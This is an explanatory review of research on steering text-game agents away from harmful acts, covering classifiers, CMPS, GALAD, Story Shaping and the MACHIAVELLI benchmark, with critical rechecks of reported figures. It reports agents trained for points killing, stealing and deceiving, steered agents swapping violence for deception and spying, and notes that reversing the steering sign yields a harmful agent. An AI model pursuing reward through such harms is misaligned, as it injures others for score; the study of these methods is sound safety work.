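One of the two groups took its knowledge of good behaviour from *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip for children. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so every description of what they do is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the strip to train a classifier to identify sentences that describe "normative" behaviour, meaning behaviour that fits a society's expectations. It correctly classified up to 90% of the sentences from the strip, and 83% and 85% of those in two other collections of text. Because norms change, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*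 (2025) includes only recent stories.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) then used the classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds. In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team and has to put on its gear, attend a meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, but neither affects its reward. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrendering. In Clerk World, the agent is a post office worker that earns reward for stamping forms but loses one form's reward each time it helps somebody.

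The wording of an action can change whether it sounds acceptable, so Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 crowd workers to describe the actions and used three descriptions of each. The classifier gives every description two scores, n⁺ for normative and n⁻ for non-normative. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

- *GG-pos* multiplies the task reward by n⁺.
- *GG-mix* multiplies the task reward by n⁺ − n⁻.
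- *GG-shaped* leaves the reward alone and multiplies z(a) by n⁺ − n⁻, where z(a) is the number that the policy network gives to action a before converting these numbers into probabilities.

GG-shaped is an example of policy shaping, which changes the agent's action values or probabilities directly instead of changing its reward.

All the agents reached the maximum task reward in Playground World and Superhero World. An agent trained on task reward alone learned to prefer the violent route through Superhero World, whereas GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped favoured the peaceful route less consistently. In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. GG-shaped helped much more often and earned about 40% of the highest task reward.

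The formulas may explain part of this pattern. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by a rating still gives zero in GG-pos and GG-mix. The problem with GG-shaped is that z(a) can be negative. If z(a) is −1 and n⁺ − n⁻ is 2, the product is −2, which makes the agent less likely to take a well-rated action.

The classifier also made odd mistakes in these worlds. On average, it scored descriptions of "shoot robbers" 0.324 for normative and 0.289 for non-normative, and descriptions of "go south" 0.279 and 0.365, so it rated shooting robbers as more normative than walking south. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World on each set of descriptions separately, two sets led to mostly peaceful behaviour. The third led to mixed behaviour because the classifier scored some of its descriptions the wrong way round.

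### Twenty-five games with hidden labels

Al Nahian and colleagues designed their worlds around moral choices, with only 12 locations in total. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses existing games instead. Its benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, contains 25 adventures from Infocom, a company that pioneered text games in the 1980s. The games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total.

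A group of computer science students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked each place where a morally significant event could happen. When a player triggers one of these events, the modified game prints a code that the benchmark converts into a label.

Every label has a valence (good or bad), a target (the agent or others) and a degree from 1 to 3.

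| | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for others | Trespassing, lying | Theft, injury | Killing, torture |
| Bad for the agent | Minor discomfort, gambling | Concussion, risk of death | Death, maiming |
| Good for others | Feeding a piranha | Helping a person altruistically | Saving a life |
| Good for the agent | Brushing teeth | A brief pleasant experience | Having its life saved |

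A failed attempt counts one degree lower than a success, but never below 1. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning that a "bad" action has something bad about it even if the circumstances might justify it. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios and agreed on the valence and target every time and on the degree 95% of the time. However, Ammanabrolu and colleagues later found less agreement among people who judged scenes in context.

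The benchmark also includes walkthroughs, in which human experts reach the maximum score by a direct route and do little unnecessary harm. Even so, 17.2% of the walkthrough actions that earned points were immoral. The games award points for gruesomely killing a lizard but none for helping an old man.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the labels only for evaluation. They consider it unrealistic to expect such detailed human feedback during training, so an agent has to get its moral knowledge from another source.

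### How CALM chooses a command

They added their morality filter to an existing game-playing agent, CALM (Contextual Action Language Model). Yao, Rao and colleagues had built CALM in *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) to deal with the enormous number of possible commands. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which gives more than 200 billion four-word combinations. Most of these, such as "eat troll with egg", are useless.

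CALM uses GPT-2, an early language model, to narrow the choice of commands. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on transcripts of people playing hundreds of text games, leaving out the games they used for evaluation. Given the last two descriptions and the command between them, the model proposes 30 possible next commands. In a room with a nailed-up door and a large rug, its suggestions include "move rug", which reveals a trap door.

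A second network then estimates a Q-value for each command. The Q-value Q(c, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it uses command a in context c and plays well afterwards. The network learns by comparing each estimate with the points the agent receives next plus the discounted value of its best following command. CALM converts the Q-values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp Q(c, a) / Σ exp Q(c, b)

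The sum covers all the proposed commands b. Commands with higher Q-values are more likely, but the agent sometimes tries the others.

Both networks contribute to CALM's performance. CALM averaged 9.4% of the maximum score across 28 games, compared with 1.8% when the agent picked at random from the proposed commands and 6.8% when GPT-2 was trained only on the game transcripts, without its usual pre-training. CALM therefore already used a language-model prior, but that prior favored commands worth trying, whether or not they were harmful.

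### A penalty of ten for harmful commands

Hendrycks and colleagues called their method Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping (CMPS). It changes the Q-values before CALM chooses:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is a score from 0 to 1 for how immoral the command sounds, and τ is a threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. In this formula γ is the size of the penalty, which they set to 10, and is not the discount factor.

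To calculate f, the program puts "I" before the command and a full stop after it, so "take painting" becomes "I take painting." It then passes the result to a classifier.

Suppose an agent in somebody else's house is choosing between taking a painting and leaving by the north door. Taking the painting earns points, so it has the higher Q-value. The threshold is 0.39, as in the experiments.

| Command | Q | f | Q′ | Probability without CMPS | Probability with CMPS |
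|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take painting | 5 | 0.80 | −5 | 88% | 0.03% |
| Go north | 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 12% | 99.97% |

CMPS reduces the probability of the theft from nearly nine in ten to about one in 3,000. If the classifier had scored the theft at only 0.35, the probability would not have changed. If both commands had exceeded the threshold, the agent would still have picked one, with the same probabilities as without CMPS, because subtracting 10 from each command's value leaves the difference between them at 2.

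Hendrycks and colleagues describe a penalty of 10 as large enough to effectively ban a command, but that depends on how many points are at stake. If the painting had a Q-value of 15, it would still be worth 5 after the penalty, and the agent would take it 88% of the time. A fixed penalty on Q-values, like one in the reward, can therefore be too small for a new task. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which used policy shaping in the same games to give agents personality traits, set the weight to 2.

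### Where the classifier learned right from wrong

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, further trained on the commonsense morality part of a dataset called ETHICS. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues compiled ETHICS to measure how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020). The commonsense morality part has about 21,000 first-person scenarios, and the model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the scenario describes.

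About 10,000 of the scenarios are one or two sentences long. Crowd workers wrote these in pairs, and the narrator does something clearly wrong in only one of each pair. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a situation and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment, and recruited English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain.

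RoBERTa-large classified 90.4% of the ordinary test scenarios correctly. On a harder test, filtered to make superficial cues less useful, it scored 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap suggests that the model often relied on cues such as alarming words, which could be a problem in games that often mention swords and trolls.

The classifier did worse on game commands than on the ordinary test. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had CALM propose 100 commands at each step of the walkthroughs, then checked the classifier's scores against the benchmark's labels. Given a random harmful command and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher 72.5% of the time. They set τ at 0.39 because this gave a false alarm rate of 10%, so if all 30 of CALM's suggestions were harmless, the filter would penalise about three.

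### Less harm for about the same score

An agent that always starts at the beginning of a game rarely gets far enough to face the game's later moral choices. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore started agents at five points in each game, 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the walkthrough. With 25 games, this gave 125 experiments for each method.

The paper's *Immorality* score adds up the degree of each harm an agent does to others in one episode. An agent that trespasses (1), steals something (2) and tries but fails to steal something else (1) scores 4. *Percent Completion* is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns. If it starts with 100 points out of a possible 350 and finishes with 110, it has earned 10 of the remaining 250, or 4%.

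They also tested an "oracle" version of CMPS, which replaces the classifier with the benchmark's own labels.

| Player | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human walkthroughs | 14.12 | 100 |

In the paper's table, CMPS reduced Immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, or 39%, with almost no change in completion. The text gives the reduction as 64%, probably because the difference was divided by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The text also gives 23 as the number of games in which CMPS did less harm, but the table shows 22. Harm rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

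The reduction varied widely between games. In *Starcross*, Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47, and in *Moonmist* it fell from 9.31 to 2.70. These two games account for about half of the total reduction, and without them the overall reduction would be about 26%. The overall result still seems repeatable. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues ran both agents again with five random seeds and a score that ignored the degree of harm, CMPS reduced that score by 37%, from 2.35 to 1.48.

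With the oracle's correct labels, the same penalty of 10 removed nearly all the harm. CMPS achieved about 41% of that reduction, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes.

CMPS also did less harm than CALM throughout training. An agent that learns from penalties has to do something harmful before it can find out that the action is bad, as POLCO's random explorer did. A filter that draws on knowledge from another source can reject a harmful command the first time it comes up. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a step towards safe exploration, since an agent shouldn't need trial and error to learn that murder is bad.

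### Changing the reward, or using the raw score

Hendrycks and colleagues compared CMPS with several other ways of using moral knowledge.

| Method | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Soft policy shaping | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Utility shaping | 2.44 | 3.96 |
| Reward shaping with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 |

Reward shaping subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent does something the classifier flags. It reduced harm less than CMPS did, and the difference was much larger with correct labels, at 1.26 against 0.13. The size of the penalties may partly explain this. A loss of 0.5 is small compared with a puzzle worth several points, while CMPS subtracts 10 from the Q-value. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the policy instead of the reward. In principle, reward shaping has the advantage of being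 able to take account of what happened after the action.

Soft policy shaping removes the threshold and subtracts 10 · f(a) from every Q-value, so small differences in the classifier's scores for harmless commands can affect the agent's choice. Suppose two harmless commands have Q-values of 5 and 3, and the classifier scores them at 0.35 and 0.05. CMPS would leave both Q-values unchanged, but soft shaping lowers them to 1.5 and 2.5, so the agent prefers the command that originally had the lower value. In the experiments, soft shaping led to more harm and less progress than CMPS.

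Utility shaping uses a model trained on a different part of ETHICS, in which people ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be. The filter penalises a command if its predicted pleasantness is too low. This allowed more harm overall than CMPS but less of the most serious kind. Degree-3 harm fell from 0.054 to 0.040, a drop of about a quarter, though the paper's text gives 34%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found that the utility model also produced some strange ratings, such as scoring "Everyone on Earth died" as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

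### Judging a command without its situation

The CMPS classifier receives the command but not the description of the room, what the agent is carrying or what has happened so far. The ETHICS paper points out that taking a penny from the street is usually acceptable, while taking cash from a wallet lying there is not. In a game, the command for both might be "take money", and without that context the classifier would give both the same score.

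The scenarios in ETHICS are meant to contain everything needed to judge them. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong because it doesn't mention a fire or anyone trapped inside. This convention is reasonable for a dataset, but a game command leaves out almost all context, so "break window" would get the same score whether the player's character was a firefighter or a burglar.

Some dangerous commands sound innocent. A filter like this could easily miss the hazard in Alt's toy-box example because "I put knife on box." doesn't mention a child. Similarly, "I light candle." doesn't mention the curtain above the candle.

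The classifier's 63.4% on the hard test is a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect stronger models of commonsense morality to improve the agent's behaviour, and the oracle result supports this. But even a person with perfect moral judgement couldn't tell from "I take money." whether somebody owned the money, so the model also needs more information about the situation.

### Hazards nobody labelled for the agent

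Jiminy Cricket comes much closer than HazardWorld to testing unlabelled hazards. CMPS learns the games from their scores, without a cost function or a sentence about what to avoid. The classifier was never trained on the games' labels, and the programmers who wrote the games in the 1980s had no reason to make their puzzles resemble ETHICS. When the classifier correctly flags a theft in *Zork I*, it is applying what it learned from other text to an event that nobody labelled for it.

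People still had to label thousands of examples of wrongdoing for ETHICS. Unlike in POLCO, these examples described everyday life instead of the agent's environment. Pre-training may help the model connect an unfamiliar command with similar behaviour in those examples. The benchmark's labels also had a small influence through the choice of τ, so the test wasn't completely blind.

The knowledge that transfers is mainly about wrongdoing, and only some dangers involve wrongdoing. The sentence "I go down stairs" describes nothing immoral, even if the stairs are rotten. The main Immorality score also excludes harm to the agent itself, though in a separate analysis CMPS reduced this harm too.

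The agents averaged less than 4% completion, so the completion figures can show only a limited amount. Human walkthroughs cause more harm in total because they finish every game, but they cause much less per percentage point of progress, 0.14 compared with 0.52 for CMPS. Most of the harm CMPS still causes is therefore probably unnecessary. But some harm earns points, and an agent that got further would meet more puzzles where the filter blocks the rewarded action. Later language models have got much further. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 reached 37.8% without hints, on a different measure of progress.

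## Building moral and social knowledge into the choice of actions, 2022 to 2023

CMPS, the morality filter from 2021, evaluated each command without its situation, and only after a language model had proposed it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues built GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation), an agent for the same 25 text adventures. It relied on a much larger model that evaluated commands together with their surroundings before play began, so that harmful commands would be proposed less often.

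### Delphi, a model of everyday judgements

The larger model, Delphi, has 11 billion parameters. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started from a language model that could already answer commonsense questions and trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi rates a situation as good, neutral or bad and adds a short verdict. For example, it labels throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude. The "bad" rating therefore covers some physical danger as well as wrongdoing.

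Many of the 1.7 million judgements are rewordings. About 1.45 million come from a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb (for example, that it's rude to run the blender at 5am). Jiang and colleagues expanded the collection by turning statements into questions, adding background and reversing the verdicts.

On examples it had not seen, Delphi separated bad situations from the rest 93.5% of the time. When the researchers added context to a situation step by step, it judged 88.7% of 259 hand-written cases correctly, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3, a large general-purpose language model. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's designers found it struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

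### Learning less from bad examples

Delphi is too large to run at every step of a game, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues used it only to score the training examples for a much smaller model, the action generator. This model has 117 million parameters and proposes commands as CALM's GPT-2 does. Passing knowledge from a large model to a small one like this is called distillation.

The examples came from transcripts of people playing more than 500 games and from programs that could play 31 games perfectly. None of the 25 test games was among them. Each example pairs a context c with the command a that the player used next. A generator normally learns from such a pair by reducing the loss

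L(seq) = −log P(a | c)

which is large when the generator gives the player's command a low probability. GALAD multiplies this by a weight:

L(AD) = λ (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L(seq)

P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that context, and λ is a constant set to 10.

Suppose two players stand in a stranger's hall. One takes a purse and the other walks north, and the generator currently gives each command a probability of 5%.

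| Command | P(bad) | L(seq) | Weight | L(AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take purse | 0.9 | 3.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Go north | 0.1 | 3.00 | 9 | 26.96 |

Training now gives "go north" nine times as much weight as the theft. If players in that hall chose only these two commands, and chose them equally often, the loss would be lowest when the generator proposed the theft 10% of the time instead of 50%.

The weight is never negative, so the generator learns less from bad examples but is never trained directly to avoid them. If nine players in ten had taken the purse, the two effects would cancel and the probability of theft would return to 50%. If every player had taken it, Delphi's rating would not change the final probability.

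GALAD also draws 40 proposals at each step. If each draw had a 10% chance of producing the theft, 40 independent draws would include it at least once about 98.5% of the time. The sampling method drops the least likely wordings, which should remove some harmful commands. But once the theft is among the proposals, nothing marks it as harmful, and the agent chooses between commands by the points it expects, as CALM does, so Ammanabrolu and colleagues are right to call this a soft constraint.

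### Where the 25% comes from

The harm scores below do not account for severity. "Relative harm" is the harm score divided by the completion percentage, because an agent that gets further has more chances to do harm. CMPS+ is CMPS with a generator trained on the same examples as GALAD's, but without Delphi's weights.

| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
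| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+ | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with reversed values | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with oracle | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

According to the abstract, GALAD reduces harmful behaviour by 25% compared with earlier approaches. That figure is the drop in relative harm, from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26.

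Even the 15% difference comes almost entirely from three games, *Deadline*, *Suspended* and *Zork I*. Without them, both agents average about 1.26. Across all the games, GALAD did less harm than CMPS in 12, more in 12 and the same amount in one.

GALAD looks better when compared with CMPS+, which is arguably the fairer comparison. The extra training examples raised CMPS's harm score by 46% (the text gives 31.4%, apparently by dividing by the larger number). GALAD learned from the same examples and did 42% less harm than CMPS+. Human players and perfect players both do whatever wins the game, so a generator that imitates them needs some correction, which Delphi's weights seem to have provided.

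The variants with shaping added a smaller version of Delphi during play. Policy shaping made little difference, since the change from 1.26 to 1.33 is within the reported variation between runs. Reward shaping clearly hurt, reducing completion by about a third. Ammanabrolu and colleagues think that points and penalties give the agent conflicting incentives while it learns, and that settling the moral question beforehand is easier. The oracle, which filters commands with the benchmark's own labels, shows how much harm was still avoidable.

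In the version with reversed values, the generator learned most from the commands that Delphi rated worst. The agent did about as much harm as CMPS+ and made slightly less progress. The researchers conclude that bad behaviour doesn't always help in these games, which seems reasonable. They also write that this agent did worse than CMPS on every measure, but its completion was slightly higher.

### The open door in Planetfall

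The main text says the harm score covers harm to the agent as well as to others, while an appendix mentions only others. The appendix is probably right, because when Ammanabrolu and colleagues included severity, CALM scored 3.17, close to the 3.13 that Hendrycks and colleagues had reported for harm to others alone.

GALAD wasn't obviously careful about its own safety. In one transcript from *Planetfall*, the agent is cleaning a corridor on a spaceship and spends several turns trying to open the escape pod. Then an explosion rocks the ship and a door slides open to port. The agent walks east, away from the door, and soon afterwards the game records the most severe kind of harm to the player, which covers death and maiming. In a transcript from *The Lurking Horror*, given as an example of beneficial behaviour, the agent tries to climb into a microwave oven.

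Walking east is not immoral in itself, so Delphi could flag it only by inferring from the description that the ship was breaking up and that the open door was the way out. But Delphi scored only the training examples, so the small generator has to detect the danger without Delphi during play.

### What people thought of the labels

All these scores depend on the benchmark's labels. To check the labels, Ammanabrolu and colleagues picked 210 labelled scenes at random and showed each scene and the 15 turns before it to five crowd workers.

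| Question | Agreement with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Is the scene morally significant? | 81% |
| Is the act good or bad? | 67% |
| Good or bad, and for whom? | 50% |
| Good or bad, for whom, and how severe? | 24% |

Some of the disagreement is there by design, because the workers could take account of circumstances that the labels ignore. But the workers had the same context as each other and still differed. Any two of them agreed on good or bad 83% of the time, which sounds high until one allows for chance. Krippendorff's α does this:

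α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here α was 0.30. If both figures measure agreement in the same way, people answering at random with the same mix of answers would have agreed about 76% of the time. For the full label, α was only 0.17.

Because of this, the researchers dropped severity and target from their main score and kept only the label of good or bad. That was sensible, but even this label matched the workers' view only two times in three. GALAD commits about one fewer harmful act than CMPS in every five episodes, and it isn't clear that ordinary readers of the transcripts would notice the difference.

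The term "commonsense morality" implies near-universal agreement. That roughly holds for ETHICS, from which the researchers removed disputed cases, but much less for judgments about a thief in a fantasy dungeon. The students who wrote the labels agreed with each other more than the workers did, but some of that agreement may have come from working together.

### Whose common sense?

Ammanabrolu and colleagues warn that Delphi's training data, the games and the added annotations lean heavily towards Western norms, which are not universal. Of the 71 workers in their check, 70% were white and 66% described themselves as liberal. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) likewise describe the people behind Delphi's judgements as mainly educated, white and American.

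The same kind of people supplied both the moral judgments Delphi learned from and those used in the benchmark. Suppose that walking into a neighbour's house without knocking is trespassing in one country and normal in another. If both Delphi and the benchmark treat it as trespassing, an agent that never does it scores well, and the results don't show that it would behave oddly in the second country.

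Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that people work out ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. They also dispute the claim that Delphi only *describes* what people think, because a model that outputs a judgement on any situation is in effect prescriptive. Whether or not this second argument holds for a public website, it applies well to GALAD, which turns a prediction about opinion into a rule of conduct by using P(bad) to decide how much the agent learns from an example.

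Talat and colleagues also object that some of Delphi's judgments are medical advice and have little to do with morality, such as its negative rating of drinking soy milk if you're allergic to soy. An agent that has to avoid accidents needs this sort of advice, and whether soy can harm someone with an allergy doesn't depend on a majority vote. Mixing such advice with other kinds of judgment is still a problem, because Delphi also gives a negative rating to drinking coffee if you're Mormon. The agent can't tell from a single probability of "bad" whether the problem is an injury, a sin or bad manners, and a designer might want very different limits on each.

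### Teaching prudence with a story

In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) taught an agent how to behave by giving it one short story about somebody doing the task well. In their game See Doctor, the agent has to get medicine. The story describes a person with a cold who drinks hot water, takes a shower, sees a doctor and gets a prescription before buying medicine. Most people would call these steps prudent, though they are not a moral matter.

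A language tool breaks the story into triples such as (you, drink, coffee). As the agent plays, another model builds up a similar list for the game. Whenever a new triple matches one from the story, the agent gives itself a reward:

r′ = r + α · r(story) + β · r(explore)

Here r is the game's own reward, r(story) is a fixed amount for each match, r(explore) is a bonus for learning new facts about the world, and α and β are weights. This is reward shaping again, but it rewards sensible acts instead of penalizing harmful ones. The story needn't fit the game exactly, because a triple that mentions coffee adds no reward if the game has none.

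Peng and colleagues compared agents with and without stories in three games, and scored them separately for optional sensible acts.

| Game | Sensible acts, with story | Without story | Maximum | Steps, with story | Without story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 (getting to work) | 3.90 | 0.40 | 4 | 16.30 | 7.25 |
| Shopping | 3.70 | 0.90 | 4 | 12.35 | 6.30 |
| See Doctor | 6.70 | 0.70 | 8 | 19.15 | 14.30 |

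Both agents won equally often, but the one with the story took longer, and a later win is worth less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a win worth 5 points is worth about 2.4 if it comes after 7 steps and 0.9 if it comes after 16. A bonus, like a penalty, can therefore be too small. Unless the bonuses for a shower and breakfast make up the difference of about 1.5 points, the agent will do better by going straight to work.

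The table mostly shows that the agent did what its story described, since the extra points were for the acts in the story. In See Doctor, these acts involved the hot water, the shower, the doctor and the prescription. Human judges did find the agent's behaviour more sensible in 9:05 and Shopping, but there were only about a dozen judges per game, and the difference in See Doctor was not statistically significant.

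The method also works whatever behaviour the story recommends, so whether the agent acts prudently depends on who writes the story. Peng and colleagues trained one agent in a fantasy town on the story of a thug who kills a watchmaker for cheating him, and 73% of the participants who judged its transcripts recognised it as the thug.

A language model can also write the stories. Peng and colleagues used ChatGPT for some of them, which brings in background knowledge that no person chose for the game. In the fantasy town, ChatGPT advised a cowardly thief to take the gold from the Sermon Hall and the manor, and to avoid the Dungeon and the magician's workshop because they might be dangerous, although nobody had told it so. When the researchers asked it to convert this advice into triples, it returned only the locations of the gold and left out the warning. Including the warning would not have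 changed the reward, because an agent earns nothing for avoiding a place.

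## Language models as players in ethically scored games, 2023 to 2026

In CMPS and GALAD, a small agent learned each game by trial and error while a separate language model supplied the moral judgement. From 2023, researchers also let large language models choose the actions themselves. Whether these models behave better than an agent trained only on its score depends heavily on what the game rewards and what the prompt asks for, even though their training text contains a great deal about theft, lying and murder.

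### MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choices

Pan, Chan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and 30 of the games form the test set. The player picks an action from a list instead of typing a command, so it doesn't need a model like CALM to propose commands.

The benchmark tracks points and achievements, and it also measures conduct in three ways. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, define them as follows:

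- *Ethical violations* are the scenes in which the agent breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against stealing. There are 13 types.
- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off.
- *Power* is the agent's ability to influence the world. It adds up four quantities over all the scenes in a playthrough: physical energy (in "watts"), money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence.

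Two of these measures ignore severity. An agent that insults people in two scenes has a disutility of 2, while one that burns down a village in a single scene has a disutility of 1. Power isn't always harmful, since a character who earns an honest wage also gains money.

Agents have more chances to misbehave in long games, so the benchmark reports each conduct score as a percentage of the average for an agent that chooses at random. A score of 100 means the agent's conduct was as bad as the random agent's average.

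### The best players behaved worst

According to *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), Pan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning agents without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. Pan and colleagues also found that language models such as GPT-4 faced a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

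Mujtaba and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons on ten of the test games. Points are a percentage of the total available.

| Player | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Agent trained with a "conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
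| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained for points committed 62% more violations than one choosing at random, so scoring high in these games evidently involves a lot of bad behaviour.

The "conscience" comes from Pan and colleagues and works much like CMPS, except that its classifier receives the scene as well as the action and scores immorality, disutility and power separately. With it, the agent kept 93% of the points and avoided nearly all of the extra violations.

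Llama 2 is the only language model in the table that plays directly. Mujtaba and colleagues used the version with 7 billion parameters because anyone can download it, whereas Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4. Llama 2 earned barely more points than random choice and committed about as many violations. This is weak evidence about its ethics, because a player that can't follow the plot won't find the violations that earn points. Even without the ethical prompt, it killed less than the random player (81 against 100). The prompt reduced its stealing from 91 to 80 but left deception at about 108.

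### Changing a trained agent's choices without retraining

Training an agent to act ethically takes hours for each game, and changing its values later means training it again. In November 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues proposed test-time policy shaping, which changes a trained agent's action probabilities while it plays, without retraining it.

They first trained a separate classifier for each type of behaviour, using scenes and actions from the benchmark's training games. Each classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a fairly small language model. In any scene, it gives every available action a a score C(a), which is higher when the action is more likely to involve, say, killing. A softmax, the same formula that CALM uses to turn Q-values into probabilities, then converts these scores:

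P(attribute)(a) = softmax(s · C(a))

The sign s is −1 if the agent should avoid the behaviour and +1 if it should seek it out. With several behaviours, the method averages their probabilities. It then mixes the result with the agent's own probabilities, P(RL):

π(a) = (1 − α) · P(RL)(a) + α · P(attribute)(a)

With α at 0 the trained agent decides alone, and with α at 1 the classifier does.

Suppose a guard blocks a gate, and the agent can kill him or bribe him. Killing has a Q-value of 5 and bribery has 3, so the trained agent kills the guard 88% of the time. The killing classifier scores killing at 2 and bribery at −2. Reversing the signs of these scores gives killing a probability of 1.8%.

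| α | Probability of killing the guard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 | 1.8% |

If killing the guard were worth far more points, the fixed penalty of 10 in CMPS could become too small, but under the mixture with α at 0.8, the probability of killing him could never rise above about 21%. However, no setting below 1 comes close to a ban when the agent strongly prefers the harmful action. At 0.8, an agent that met 20 such guards would kill about four.

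Like soft policy shaping in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, the formula has no threshold, so the classifier also influences choices that have nothing to do with killing. The problem could be large because the data contain nearly 100 examples with killing and almost 20,000 without.

On average, the classifiers were right 88.8% of the time and caught 89.6% of positive cases. Mujtaba and colleagues prioritized catching positives because a missed one may lead to a violation. If both averages held for killing across the full data, the classifier would catch about 90 killings and raise about 2,200 false alarms.

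### What the steering cost

The ten games include *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*. Mujtaba and colleagues picked them because they contain the ten most common violations and cover them well, so they probably offer more opportunities for violations than a random selection would. Each agent played ten times. The "oracle" chooses actions using the benchmark's own labels.

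| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points (α = 0) | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise the result at α = 0.5, where violations fell by 62 points and power by 67. But at that setting the agent behaved about as well as a random player and did not score much better. Training had added 17.7 points to the random player's score of 12.0, and the steered agent kept only about a fifth of that gain. The agent with the built-in conscience kept nearly nine tenths of it, with violations at 106. Mujtaba and colleagues write that their method outperforms agents shaped during training, which is true only of conduct. The older method looks like a much better trade-off between points and conduct in these games. The newer method's advantage is that a user can change α,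 or the behaviour to avoid, without any retraining.

The totals in the table also understate how much the method reduces a single behaviour. Each agent was steered away from only one type of violation, and the table averages over these agents. With α at 1, steering away from killing reduced killing from 162 to 50, and steering away from intended harm reduced intended harm from 172 to 47. Other violations often took their place. Agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games offer milder wrongs as the alternative to violence. An agent that bribes or lies to a guard instead of killing him still adds one violation to the total.

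Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the sign s to steer agents that already had an artificial conscience towards harm. Killing, deception and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of agents trained only for points. The researchers present this as a way to undo training that instilled the wrong values, but someone who wanted a harmful agent could use the same method and classifier equally well.

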